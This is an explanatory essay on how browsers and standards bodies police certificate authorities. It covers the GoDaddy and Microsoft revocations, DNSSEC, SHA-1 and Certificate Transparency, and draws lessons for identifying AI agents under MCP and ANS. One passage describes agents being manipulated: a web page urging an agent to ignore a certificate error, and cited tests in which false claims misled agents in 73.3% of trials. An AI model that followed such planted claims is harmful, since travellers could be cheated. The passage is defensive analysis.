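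Passing an audit is weak evidence that a CA issues certificates correctly. TURKTRUST and eMudhra both passed theirs while their faulty certificates were in place. Unmitigated Risk notes that the CA picks the roughly 3% of certificates that auditors review, but argues that enough audits should have caught at least one of Fina's twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1. Even a random 3% sample would have had only about a 31% chance (1 − 0.97¹²) of including at least one of the twelve.

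CAs publish their incident reports on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone can ask questions. A browser maker deciding whether to remove a CA can look there for a pattern of failures.

### Removing a large issuer in stages

When browser makers dropped DigiNotar in 2011, its customers had to find a new CA within days. Symantec, one of the world's largest CAs, had issued improper certificates over several years, including test certificates for domains it did not control. Dropping it as abruptly would have cut off a large part of the web. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* recounts that Google and Mozilla instead announced in 2017 that they would phase out trust in Symantec.

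Google's final schedule, published in September 2017, required new Symantec certificates to be issued from another company's systems starting that December. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it stopped accepting all the others from Symantec's old systems. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which had to replace customers' certificates before those dates.

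Entrust lost Chrome's trust in 2024 without a break-in. Google, and then Mozilla, cited years of compliance failures. Chrome continued to accept Entrust certificates that had appeared in the public logs by 11 November 2024 and rejected later ones. If the booking company had bought a 398-day certificate from Entrust on 1 November, it could have used the certificate until early December 2025 and would then have had to get a new one from a different CA.

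| CA | What browsers rejected | Time customers had to switch |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | All its certificates | Days |
| Symantec | Existing certificates, in two stages | About 7 or 13 months from the final schedule |
| Entrust | Only certificates issued after a cut-off date | Until their existing certificates expired |

Entrust's removal, which applied only to certificates issued after a cut-off date, disrupted customers the least, but this method works only if the browser can trust the issue date. A dishonest CA could backdate a certificate, as Mozilla found the Chinese CA WoSign had done before its removal in 2016. Chrome therefore used the timestamps from independent logs. A cut-off date also leaves existing certificates working, so it suits a careless CA better than one whose records an intruder has altered.

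Much of the software that agents use cannot apply such a cut-off, because it has only a list of trusted roots and does not check log timestamps. Its makers would have had to either keep accepting all Entrust certificates or remove Entrust's roots and reject certificates that Chrome still accepted.

### GoDaddy's 403,643 certificates

Each CA publishes a practice statement that describes what its certificates contain. In October 2026 an outsider told GoDaddy that some of its certificates, including those sold under its Starfield brand, did not match its statement. The differences were in a code number that identifies the issuing policy and in a link to the policy document. Neither affects the domain name, the key or the encryption.

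*GoDaddy*, the company's preliminary incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, lists 404,607 affected certificates, about 98% of them ordinary domain-validated ones. GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, corrected the document and then resumed. Replacements with the same policy fields would therefore have been compliant, but the existing certificates had violated the version in force when GoDaddy issued them.

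In that situation, the Forum's rules require revocation within five days. In its second report on Mozilla Bugzilla, GoDaddy put the deadline at 23:45 UTC on 18 October and warned that the company would miss it.

| Time (UTC) | Certificates revoked |
|---|---|
| 18 October, 23:45 (deadline) | 170,566 |
| 19 October, 05:29 | 227,422 |
| Final count, reported on 22 October | 378,067 |

According to *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026), GoDaddy corrected the total to 403,643 certificates on 22 October. Of these, 25,576 had already expired, so GoDaddy revoked 378,067. News reports of 404,607 revocations were therefore 26,540 too high. According to *GoDaddy Revoking 404,607 TLS Certificates Following Compliance Failures* (Baran, 2026), a customer notice dates the revocation to 21 October. The revocation was therefore about three days late. If the counts are comparable, GoDaddy revoked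 207,501 certificates, or 55%, after the deadline.

GoDaddy revoked nearly 57,000 certificates in less than six hours after the deadline. At that speed it could have finished in another 15 hours. The rest probably took longer because customers had to install replacements, and GoDaddy was contacting them by email, text message and phone.

Some customers were not ready. GBC's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) reported that some Gibraltar government sites might be inaccessible or show security warnings. The government advised people not to bypass the warnings, although nobody had attacked the sites. Etail Solutions, whose web application was also affected, called the problem "purely a compliance issue" in a notice reproduced in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026).

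GoDaddy had been slower in a more dangerous case. In November 2021 it discovered that an intruder had accessed 457,911 of its customers' private keys, and the rules required it to revoke the certificates within 24 hours. iTnews' *GoDaddy took weeks to revoke compromised certificates* reports that GoDaddy had revoked only 17,300 after three days and took another ten days to finish. It also revoked up to 125,000 replacement certificates by mistake. In January 2025 it was late again in revoking 35 certificates whose keys had leaked, because its email system had quarantined the reports (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025).

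### Whether strict rules make users safer

Microsoft's CA had a much larger mismatch. In July 2024 it published a policy saying that certain certificates lacked a technical field they had always contained. An outside researcher reported the error in April 2025, when about 75 million of the affected certificates were still valid. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*, the company explained that revoking them all at once would create revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, which could break checks on good certificates. It planned to revoke them in weekly batches until 15 November 2025, more than six months after the deadline, and many would expire before they were revoked.

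One commenter compared the revocation to recalling washing machines over a misprint in the manual. Another asked whether Microsoft expected to remain a trusted CA, since Entrust's removal had started with a similar event.

CAs and browser makers had the same argument in October 2025, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 66 Meeting in Warsaw, Poland* (2025). Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a Greek CA, proposed allowing 90 days for revocation when a certificate broke only the CA's own policy. Zacharopoulos cited a CA whose certificates lasted one second longer than its policy allowed, though the Forum's rules permitted that length. Zacharopoulos argued that if such slips lead to mass revocation, CAs will stop promising more than the rules require.

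Chrome's representative opposed extending the deadline because people use these policies to judge risk, and an extension would make the policies less reliable without encouraging automation. Apple's Clint Wilson pointed out that a CA can seriously violate its own policy, and cause harm, without breaking the Forum's rules. Ben Wilson of Mozilla suggested a period shorter than 90 days, but expected that it would be difficult to define which mistakes cause real harm.

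In a case at SSL.com in April 2026, a supplier's software had run the CA's domain checks from several network locations without fully following the rules. SSL.com wrote in its *Compliance Update* (2026) that the checks had succeeded and there was no security issue, but it still carried out a mass revocation. A fault in how a CA checks domains could let an attacker get a certificate, even if none did this time.

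That year, HARICA issued certificates that did not match its own policy, which it had changed to follow Chrome's new rule on client certificates (Mozilla Bugzilla's *HARICA*, 2026). CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) told customers of one certificate service that all server certificates issued from 27 March to 20 July would be revoked on 25 July. These included certificates that administrators had just renewed because of an earlier incident.

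Revoking GoDaddy's certificates probably protected no one directly. But a mass revocation tests whether a CA could replace its certificates quickly if someone stole the keys, and GoDaddy had failed that test in 2021. Mozilla now requires CAs to rehearse mass revocation every year. Let's Encrypt (2026) ran its latest rehearsal on a test system, with a plan to signal customers' renewal software to renew immediately. A rehearsal like this causes no outages, but it can't show whether every customer's real server would install the new certificate.

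A longer deadline for revoking certificates with harmless mismatches therefore seems reasonable, provided that the CA still has to report the mismatches publicly and rehearse for emergencies. In March 2026 the CA/Browser Forum (2026) discussed letting each CA mark in advance the parts of its policy that went beyond the common rules. Mistakes in those parts would have a longer deadline or require no revocation. From March 2029 certificates will last at most 47 days, so a 90-day deadline would have the same effect as not requiring revocation.

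Agent software could also avoid some outages by reading the reason for a revocation. The right code for GoDaddy's certificates was "superseded", while the code for a stolen key is "keyCompromise". A travel-booking agent could keep fetching prices from a site with a "superseded" certificate but refuse to pay until the site installed a new one. In the Warsaw discussion, Ben Wilson raised the possibility of letting users bypass the error for some codes, but another participant insisted that software should reject every revoked certificate. Wilson also guessed that more than half of revocations give no specific reason.

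### A few companies with the power to remove a CA

Browser makers apply these rules with a lot of discretion. In July 2024 DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke 83,267 certificates because of a fault in its domain checks. Some customers ran critical infrastructure and could not replace their certificates in time. After talks with browser representatives, DigiCert (2024) announced that it could delay revocation in exceptional circumstances. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert*, Chrome's team wrote that this delay alone was not a reason for enforcement, but that the team worried late revocation was becoming routine.

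Entrust's long record may well have justified harsher treatment, but a removed CA cannot appeal to an independent body. Google and Microsoft also have a commercial interest in removal decisions, because they can remove CAs that compete with their own. In September 2025, Google's CA had issued 8.9% of unexpired web certificates and Microsoft's 3.5%, according to Unmitigated Risk.

The European Union tried to give governments more of this power. Its eIDAS rules cover qualified website certificates, which identify the organization behind a site. National supervisors decide which CAs may issue them. Under a provisional agreement of November 2023, browsers would have to accept those CAs. Unmitigated Risk objected that this could force browsers to trust badly run CAs, and that many of the system's auditors are general IT auditors who know little about certificates.

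The EU adopted the law in 2024. It requires browsers to recognize the certificates and display the owner's identity, but its preamble lets browser makers choose how they secure connections. A browser maker may block particular certificates over well-founded security concerns. It must then inform the authorities, and the national supervisor can ask it to lift the block if the certificates keep their official status.

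The case of Fina, which was on the EU's list, tests both sides' claims. Most browser makers had judged Fina separately and not accepted it, which protected their users. But Microsoft, which also makes a browser, had accepted it. The case supports having several independent gatekeepers more than leaving the decision to browser makers alone.

It also helps to separate a certificate's evidence of who owns a site from its evidence of which key belongs to the site. A browser could accept a government-approved CA's evidence of ownership and still apply its own rules about which CAs may certify the key. When dealing with agents, a payment tool could likewise accept a national company register as evidence of who operates book.example without letting that register approve keys.

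### Who could remove a bad issuer of agent identities

Several organizations could supervise the issuers of agent credentials, but their powers differ:

| Organization | What it could withdraw | Likely evidence | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation projects | An issuer's place in a project's software or default lists | Public logs and reports from participants | Members sell domain names, certificates or agents |
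| Domain registries | A domain name, and with it the agents named under it | Abuse complaints and court orders | They earn money from each name |
| Large AI and cloud companies | An issuer's acceptance in their own products | Their own traffic and public logs | They may compete with the issuer |
| NIST | Its guidance or support for a method | Research and public comments | Few commercial ones, but it is part of one government |

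The Linux Foundation hosts MCP, A2A, DNS-AID and ANS, so its projects are a natural place to agree on rules. But each relying party chooses which private CAs' roots to install for ANS, and a steering committee cannot delete a root from another company's payment tool. If 1,000 companies had installed the root of a CA that then lost its key, each would have to remove the root itself.

A domain registry can act faster, but its main tool, suspension, is too broad. Suspending book.example would take the company's website and email offline along with its agents. It also would not stop a private CA from issuing false identities for other domains.

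In early 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, began work on standards for AI agents, including standards for identity and authorization. It could define what a competent issuer has to do, and federal agencies could require that from their suppliers. But NIST does not control which issuers private companies accept.

Large platforms are the closest equivalent to browser makers, because they supply the software that accepts or rejects a credential. Cloudflare already checks Web Bot Auth signatures for many websites, so it could block an operator's keys on all of them at once. That would protect small websites that have no security staff. But Cloudflare could also shut out an honest operator by mistake, and the operator might struggle to find out why.

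### GoDaddy's several roles

GoDaddy combines more of these interests than most. It sells domain names, runs a public CA, and still holds three of the five seats on the ANS steering committee. A rule requiring every agent to have a domain and a certificate would bring it customers for both.

Suppose GoDaddy's CA again took 13 days to revoke certificates with stolen keys, and the committee had to decide whether ANS software should reject that CA by default. If each member had one vote and a simple majority decided, GoDaddy's three members could settle the question themselves.

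The move to the Linux Foundation partly separates the roles. After the first election, due by November 2027, GoDaddy could hold at most two of the five seats. But a seat limit does not stop members from voting on their own employer's case, and a rival CA with a seat would have an interest in the opposite result. The project could require members to step aside when their employer is involved. It could also publish the evidence and reasons for each decision.

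Root programmes also supervise part of what GoDaddy does for ANS. If GoDaddy mishandles a public server certificate, it has to answer questions on Bugzilla, and Chrome can remove it from its root store. The identity certificates come from private CAs, which those programmes don't supervise. An issuer could therefore lose its public certificate business for poor security and still vouch for agents.

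Payment companies might supervise those private CAs better, because they can lose money when they accept a false agent. A payment company that had to refund the traveller's €600 would have a direct reason to reject a careless issuer, which a browser maker usually lacks. It could demand log receipts and public incident reports, then lower the payment limit for an issuer's agents from €600 to €100 and then to zero. It would lose that incentive if its contract passed the loss back to the traveller. It might also reject small issuers because checking them cost more than their business was worth.

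## Whether the comparison holds, and when to act on it

Payment companies could refuse badly issued agent credentials, but nobody has given them that job. One response is to build strict checks into the agent protocols now, while changing them is still fairly easy. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, argue for this from the history of the internet. The case has three premises:

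1. The web's failures came from its design as well as from careless operators.
2. Agent protocols share that design.
3. Repairs cost more after a protocol has spread.

Bucknall and colleagues do not claim to have measured a security deficit in MCP. They argue that the conditions for one exist.

### Careless operators and a risky design

Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)*, collected more than 1,300 CA incidents and studied 379 in detail. Help Net Security's *Analysis reveals the most common causes behind mis-issued SSL/TLS certificates* lists software bugs first, then CAs' failure to follow the rules. Bugs accounted for 24%, according to a podcast by the CA Sectigo. By this count, the operators are mostly to blame.

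But counting causes gives a wrong link in a policy document the same weight as the break-in at DigiNotar. The design determined how much harm each mistake could do. If browsers had accepted DigiNotar's certificates only for Dutch government sites, its poor security could not have exposed Gmail users in Iran. Better operators would have failed less often, and a narrower design would have made each failure less serious, so the first premise holds.

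The designers were not careless either, since the protocols suited the internet's first users and the user base changed later. Those first users were a small group of academics who mostly trusted each other, and many of them thought strong security was neither practical nor desirable. In November 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network.

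### What waiting costs

On 1 January 1983 ARPANET, the US defense network that preceded the internet, permanently switched off its original protocol and required every machine to use TCP/IP, which the internet still runs on. Nobody could force a switch like that on the internet today. The IETF standardized a newer addressing system, IPv6, in 1998, but it still serves only about half of internet users. The IETF standardized HTTPS in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default.

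MCP has spread much faster than the internet did. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential servers in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

MCP also already has old decisions to support. In March 2025 its designers added a login system that relied on dynamic client registration, a way for a program to sign itself up with a server it has not used before. Many server developers lacked the expertise to set it up safely, and one study found flaws in it on 96.6% of the servers tested. Eight months later, in the November 2025 version, the designers made another method the preferred one but kept dynamic client registration as a fallback so that existing programs would not break.

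### An early repair that few people use

DNSSEC started early but still has limited use, which suggests that timing alone doesn't decide adoption. The IETF first specified it in the 1990s, when the web was still small, and published the modern version in 2005. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports 2025 figures of 36% and 7%. CircleID explains that the first is the share of users' queries that went through resolvers that check signatures, and the second is the share of domains that had a complete chain of signatures to check. If the two were unrelated, DNSSEC would have protected about 2.5% (0.36 × 0.07) of queries for randomly chosen domains.

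Popular domains are no better protected. SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled* reports that the largest services do not use DNSSEC on their main domains. In September 2026, 10.36% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed domains, and only 0.54% were validated end to end, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026).

Whoever adopts DNSSEC takes a risk for a benefit that depends on other people. The booking company can sign its records, but this protects only customers whose resolvers check them. When a domain owner makes a mistake, an internet provider that checks signatures gets the complaints, while customers of a provider that doesn't check notice nothing. Slides from APNIC (2025) list networks in Romania, Norway, Portugal and South Africa that were turning the checks off. APNIC (2024) reported that its chief scientist,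 Geoff Huston, regards DNSSEC as a market failure. Lewis (2024), in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, agrees about the economics but suspects that the design also discourages adoption.

Browser makers could have forced DNSSEC adoption by requiring DANE, which depends on it. ImperialViolet's *Why not DANE in browsers* (2015), by Google's Adam Langley, explains why they did not. To block false certificates, a browser would have to reject every connection for which it could not fetch the DANE record, because otherwise an attacker could block the lookup. But in past tests, about 4% of users could not fetch a less common type of DNS record, according to a Langley comment quoted in *Why DANE isn't going to win* (2015). Chrome had more than two billion installations by 2018, so at that rate a strict rule might have cut off 80 million of them.

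Software can now handle most DNSSEC maintenance, and already does for Swiss, Swedish and Czech domains. APNIC notes that .com, which has 42% of all domain names, cannot use this automation until ICANN approves it. CAs also now partly enforce DNSSEC. Since March 2026, they have had to check the signatures of any signed domain before issuing a certificate for it.

### Two late repairs that spread

SHA-1 is a hash function that CAs once used when signing certificates. In 2005 cryptographers showed that collisions, pairs of files with the same hash, were about 2,000 times easier to find than expected. An attacker with a suitable collision could get a CA to sign a harmless certificate and then move the signature to a false one. In 2014, about 90% of encrypted websites still used SHA-1.

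Mill explains in *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* why careful website owners could not solve this alone. Even if the booking company had replaced its certificate, an attacker could have forged a SHA-1 certificate for book.example, and any browser that still accepted SHA-1 would have accepted the forgery. The company's customers were safe only once their browsers rejected SHA-1.

The Chromium Blog (2014) announced that Chrome would mark SHA-1 sites as less secure, in stages. CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff* reported that the share of popular encrypted sites using SHA-1 had fallen to almost a third by September 2015 and soon fell to about 15%. Less popular sites were slower. Threatpost reported in late 2016 that 35% of websites in one company's survey still used SHA-1, which Chrome was due to reject at the end of January 2017. Researchers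 announced the first practical collision on 23 February 2017, the day before Firefox's ban reached its last users, according to Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017).

Browsers were too slow to drop MD5, the hash function used before SHA-1. Researchers used a collision to forge a certificate in 2008, but Chrome still accepted MD5 until 2011. In 2012 researchers uncovered Flame, spyware that relied on another MD5 forgery.

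Certificate Transparency took about five years to go from a standard to a general requirement. Chrome required logging for EV certificates in January 2015, for new Symantec certificates in June 2016, and for all new certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Google had postponed the last date by six months, according to its *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues found in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that most CAs had waited until the month before the EV deadline to comply. In September 2018, 99.5% of the connections covered by the general rule complied.

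| Change | Starting point | Use or result | What browsers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | Specified in the 1990s | 7% of domains in 2025 | Did not require it |
| HTTPS | Standardized in 2000 | Over 95% of web traffic in 2026 | Warned about unencrypted sites |
| End of SHA-1 | Weakness shown in 2005 | Chrome and Firefox rejected it by February 2017 | Warned, then rejected |
| Certificate Transparency | Standardized in 2013 | 99.5% of covered connections in 2018 | Rejected unlogged certificates |

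The HTTPS traffic figure comes from Qrator's *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026). A US government mandate and free certificates from Let's Encrypt also helped HTTPS spread, so browsers were not the only cause. Certificate Transparency had the further advantage that a few CAs could do the work for millions of websites, whereas key pinning, which each website had to set up for itself, hardly spread. Cloudflare also logged certificates before any browser required it to, and its customers made up 42.4% of the complying sites among the 10,000 most popular.

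Code signing uses certificates similar to the web's but has no equivalent of the browser makers. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* finds that code signing has fallen behind the web and is slower to withdraw trust from CAs that misbehave. Four or five cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a repair spreads when somebody can refuse whatever does not comply. Each year of delay also gives attackers more time and leaves more programs that a repair could break.

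### Who could refuse an agent

People reach websites through a browser, but there is no one kind of product that all agents go through. The official MCP libraries come closest, because many developers build on them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that these libraries could warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server.

The people who maintain such libraries may not want that role. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that the official libraries could start a server on the user's machine by passing a command from a configuration file to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who could change the file could run any program. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, but it would have stopped every existing server of this kind until its author published a new description file. Anthropic replied that MCP treats the configuration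 file as trusted, and that application developers have to protect it. This division of work is reasonable, but it leaves thousands of developers to make the same decision separately.

Browser makers also risked losing users when they enforced new rules. Stark and colleagues found that some people who saw logging errors switched to another browser, and that users clicked past 49% of these warnings. An agent developer can avoid a strict library just as easily, by changing a setting or choosing another library. A payment tool is harder to avoid if the merchant accepts no other way to pay. The tool could refuse any agent without a log receipt and a narrow token, but it could not affect a free skill that reads the traveller's files.

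### How agents differ from people with browsers

Part of the second premise doesn't depend on the comparison, because ANS, Web Bot Auth and the MCP registry use DNS and web certificates directly and so inherit the faults of both. The comparison is weaker where it depends on how the program using a credential behaves.

A program can repeat a check many times without becoming less thorough. Suppose the travel agent compares 40 booking services and, for each, checks the certificate, its revocation status, the log and the stored key. At a tenth of a second per check, all 160 checks take 16 seconds. Few people would wait that long or read 40 warnings.

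An AI model, however, can be persuaded. A web page might claim that its certificate error is due to maintenance and ask visitors to continue. Developers can prevent this by putting the check in ordinary code that the model cannot override. That does not help with decisions only the model can make, such as whether a hotel's description is believable. Bucknall and colleagues compare these attacks to phishing, but note that people's vulnerability to scams changes little over time, while companies often update the models behind agents. An update may make an agent harder or easier to fool.

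Agents are also easy to copy, and many exist only briefly. *Upgrade or Switch* (2025) argues that the web's revocation systems could not handle trillions of certificate holders. Raskar and colleagues propose credentials that last less than five minutes. A million agents would then need at least 3,333 new credentials a second, six times as many as if they renewed every half hour, as is usual with SPIFFE.

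Many companies are not yet at the point of choosing between these schemes. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Revoking a shared key cuts off every agent that uses it.

### What counts as the same agent

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a trained model from an agent set up with it, and both from the process running at a given moment. Adding the operator gives four meanings of "the same agent":

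| What stays the same | Possible evidence | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Domain name and certificate | Model, instructions and tools |
| Model | Hash of the model's weights (its learned numbers) | Instructions, tools and operator |
| Version | Hash of the instructions and list of tools | The model, if another company hosts it |
| Running instance | Short-lived certificate for one process | What the agent does next |

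Suppose the booking company has registered its agent as version 1.4.0 and replaces the AI model behind it on Monday to save money. The website, key, instructions and published description stay the same. On Tuesday the travel agent program runs all its checks and finds that the certificate is valid, the key and description match its stored copies, and the log has an entry for version 1.4.0.

The new model may still behave very differently. The false claims that Louck and colleagues tested succeeded in 73.3% of trials, but in only 1.2% on one other company's model. If the booking company's switch raised the rate from 1.2% to 73.3%, misled bookings would rise from 12 to 733 per 1,000 at hotels that made such a claim. At €115 each, travellers' losses on those 1,000 bookings would rise from €1,380 to €84,295.

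ANS relies on the company to register the switch as a new version, but the company might not know about the switch if an outside supplier replaced the model without changing its name. Even if the company did register it, the travel agent would learn only that its old test results no longer applied, and could then limit the booking agent to small payments until it had repeated the tests.

Which meaning applies depends on what has gone wrong. A cheated traveller needs to know who the operator is, because nobody can sue a model. An auditor's report applies only to the model and version the auditor tested. The company can stop one faulty copy among twenty only if it can identify that running instance. A web certificate mainly helps identify the operator, so the second premise holds for names and keys but not for behavior.

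### Standards that come too early

An early standard can also fix the wrong design in place. In the 1980s, international standards bodies developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to TCP/IP. The European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC all backed it. But its committees tried to complete the specifications before anyone had working software, and trying to satisfy every party made the result very complicated. By the early 1990s, many committee members were using TCP/IP to email each other about OSI. X.509, the format of today's web certificates, is one part of OSI that survived.

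Agent protocols may be at a similar stage. ANS changed its names, certificates and records within a year of its first draft. Otsuka and colleagues argue that engineering alone cannot close the largest gaps in agent identity, such as checking what an agent intends, and that basic research has to come first. MCP's dynamic client registration is even harder to reconcile with the argument for acting early, because it was an early safeguard that turned out to be a mistake. A powerful enforcer could have made the mistake worse by requiring every server to use it.

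This objection is strongest against detailed rules on how to identify an agent or measure its behavior. It is weaker against strict defaults, because designers can loosen them later without breaking existing programs. If MCP's libraries had launched only verified servers from the beginning, a later version could have allowed others. Adding that restriction now would stop servers that people already use. However, some developers might have chosen an easier protocol if MCP had been strict from the start.

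It also makes sense to plan early for replacing whatever turns out to be wrong. In the dispute over SHA-1, Google's Ryan Sleevi argued that a website unable to change its certificate within 12 weeks had a far more serious security problem. Designers of agent protocols could give each login method an end date when they introduce it, and extend the date if the method still works well.

### A world of a few platforms

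Agents may never need an open identity system. Seethiraju and colleagues note that most agents have so far worked inside closed platforms, where Claude agents, for example, can find other Claude agents through the platform's registry. They expect this to change and want DNS to connect the platforms, which would benefit their employer, Verisign.

A single platform has advantages. If one company ran both the travel agent and the booking agent, it could identify each from its own records, stop either at once and refund the traveller. Several platforms could also make private agreements. Ten platforms would need at most 45 agreements to cover every pair, which their lawyers could manage, but 1,000 independent companies would need 499,500.

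How urgent an open system is therefore depends on how many independent companies will want their agents to deal with strangers. If nearly all agents stay on ten platforms, building one now would waste effort. But if an open system comes only after the platforms have grown, the platforms will have little reason to accept outside agents, and a small hotel may have to pay each platform to be found. The platforms still need DNS and certificates to reach the hotel's own website, so repairing those systems is worthwhile in either case.

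### Small developers and privacy

Strict rules can shut people out. The browser makers' plan to retire SHA-1 slowed in 2015 because many older devices could not use its replacement, according to InfoQ (2016). Before Let's Encrypt, the price and difficulty of getting a certificate kept many small websites from using HTTPS. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web risk" among the limits of a proposal from the OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards.

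If every agent needed a legal identity check costing €300 a year, a company with 30,000 bookings a year would pay one cent per booking, while a student whose agent made 30 would pay €10. Free, automatic checks would avoid this disparity, as they did for HTTPS, but software can't easily confirm a student's identity.

A permanent identity can also harm the customer it is supposed to protect. If the traveller's agent presented the same key to every hotel, the hotels could combine their records and learn where the traveller planned to go. A hotel that recognized the agent on its third visit might guess that the traveller was keen and raise the price from €380 to €400.

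The travel agent does not need to identify itself to compare prices. It could use a new key for each search and show a longer-lasting identity only to the payment tool, which has to verify whose money it is spending. The hotel would not need the guest's name until the traveller booked, after it had quoted €380.
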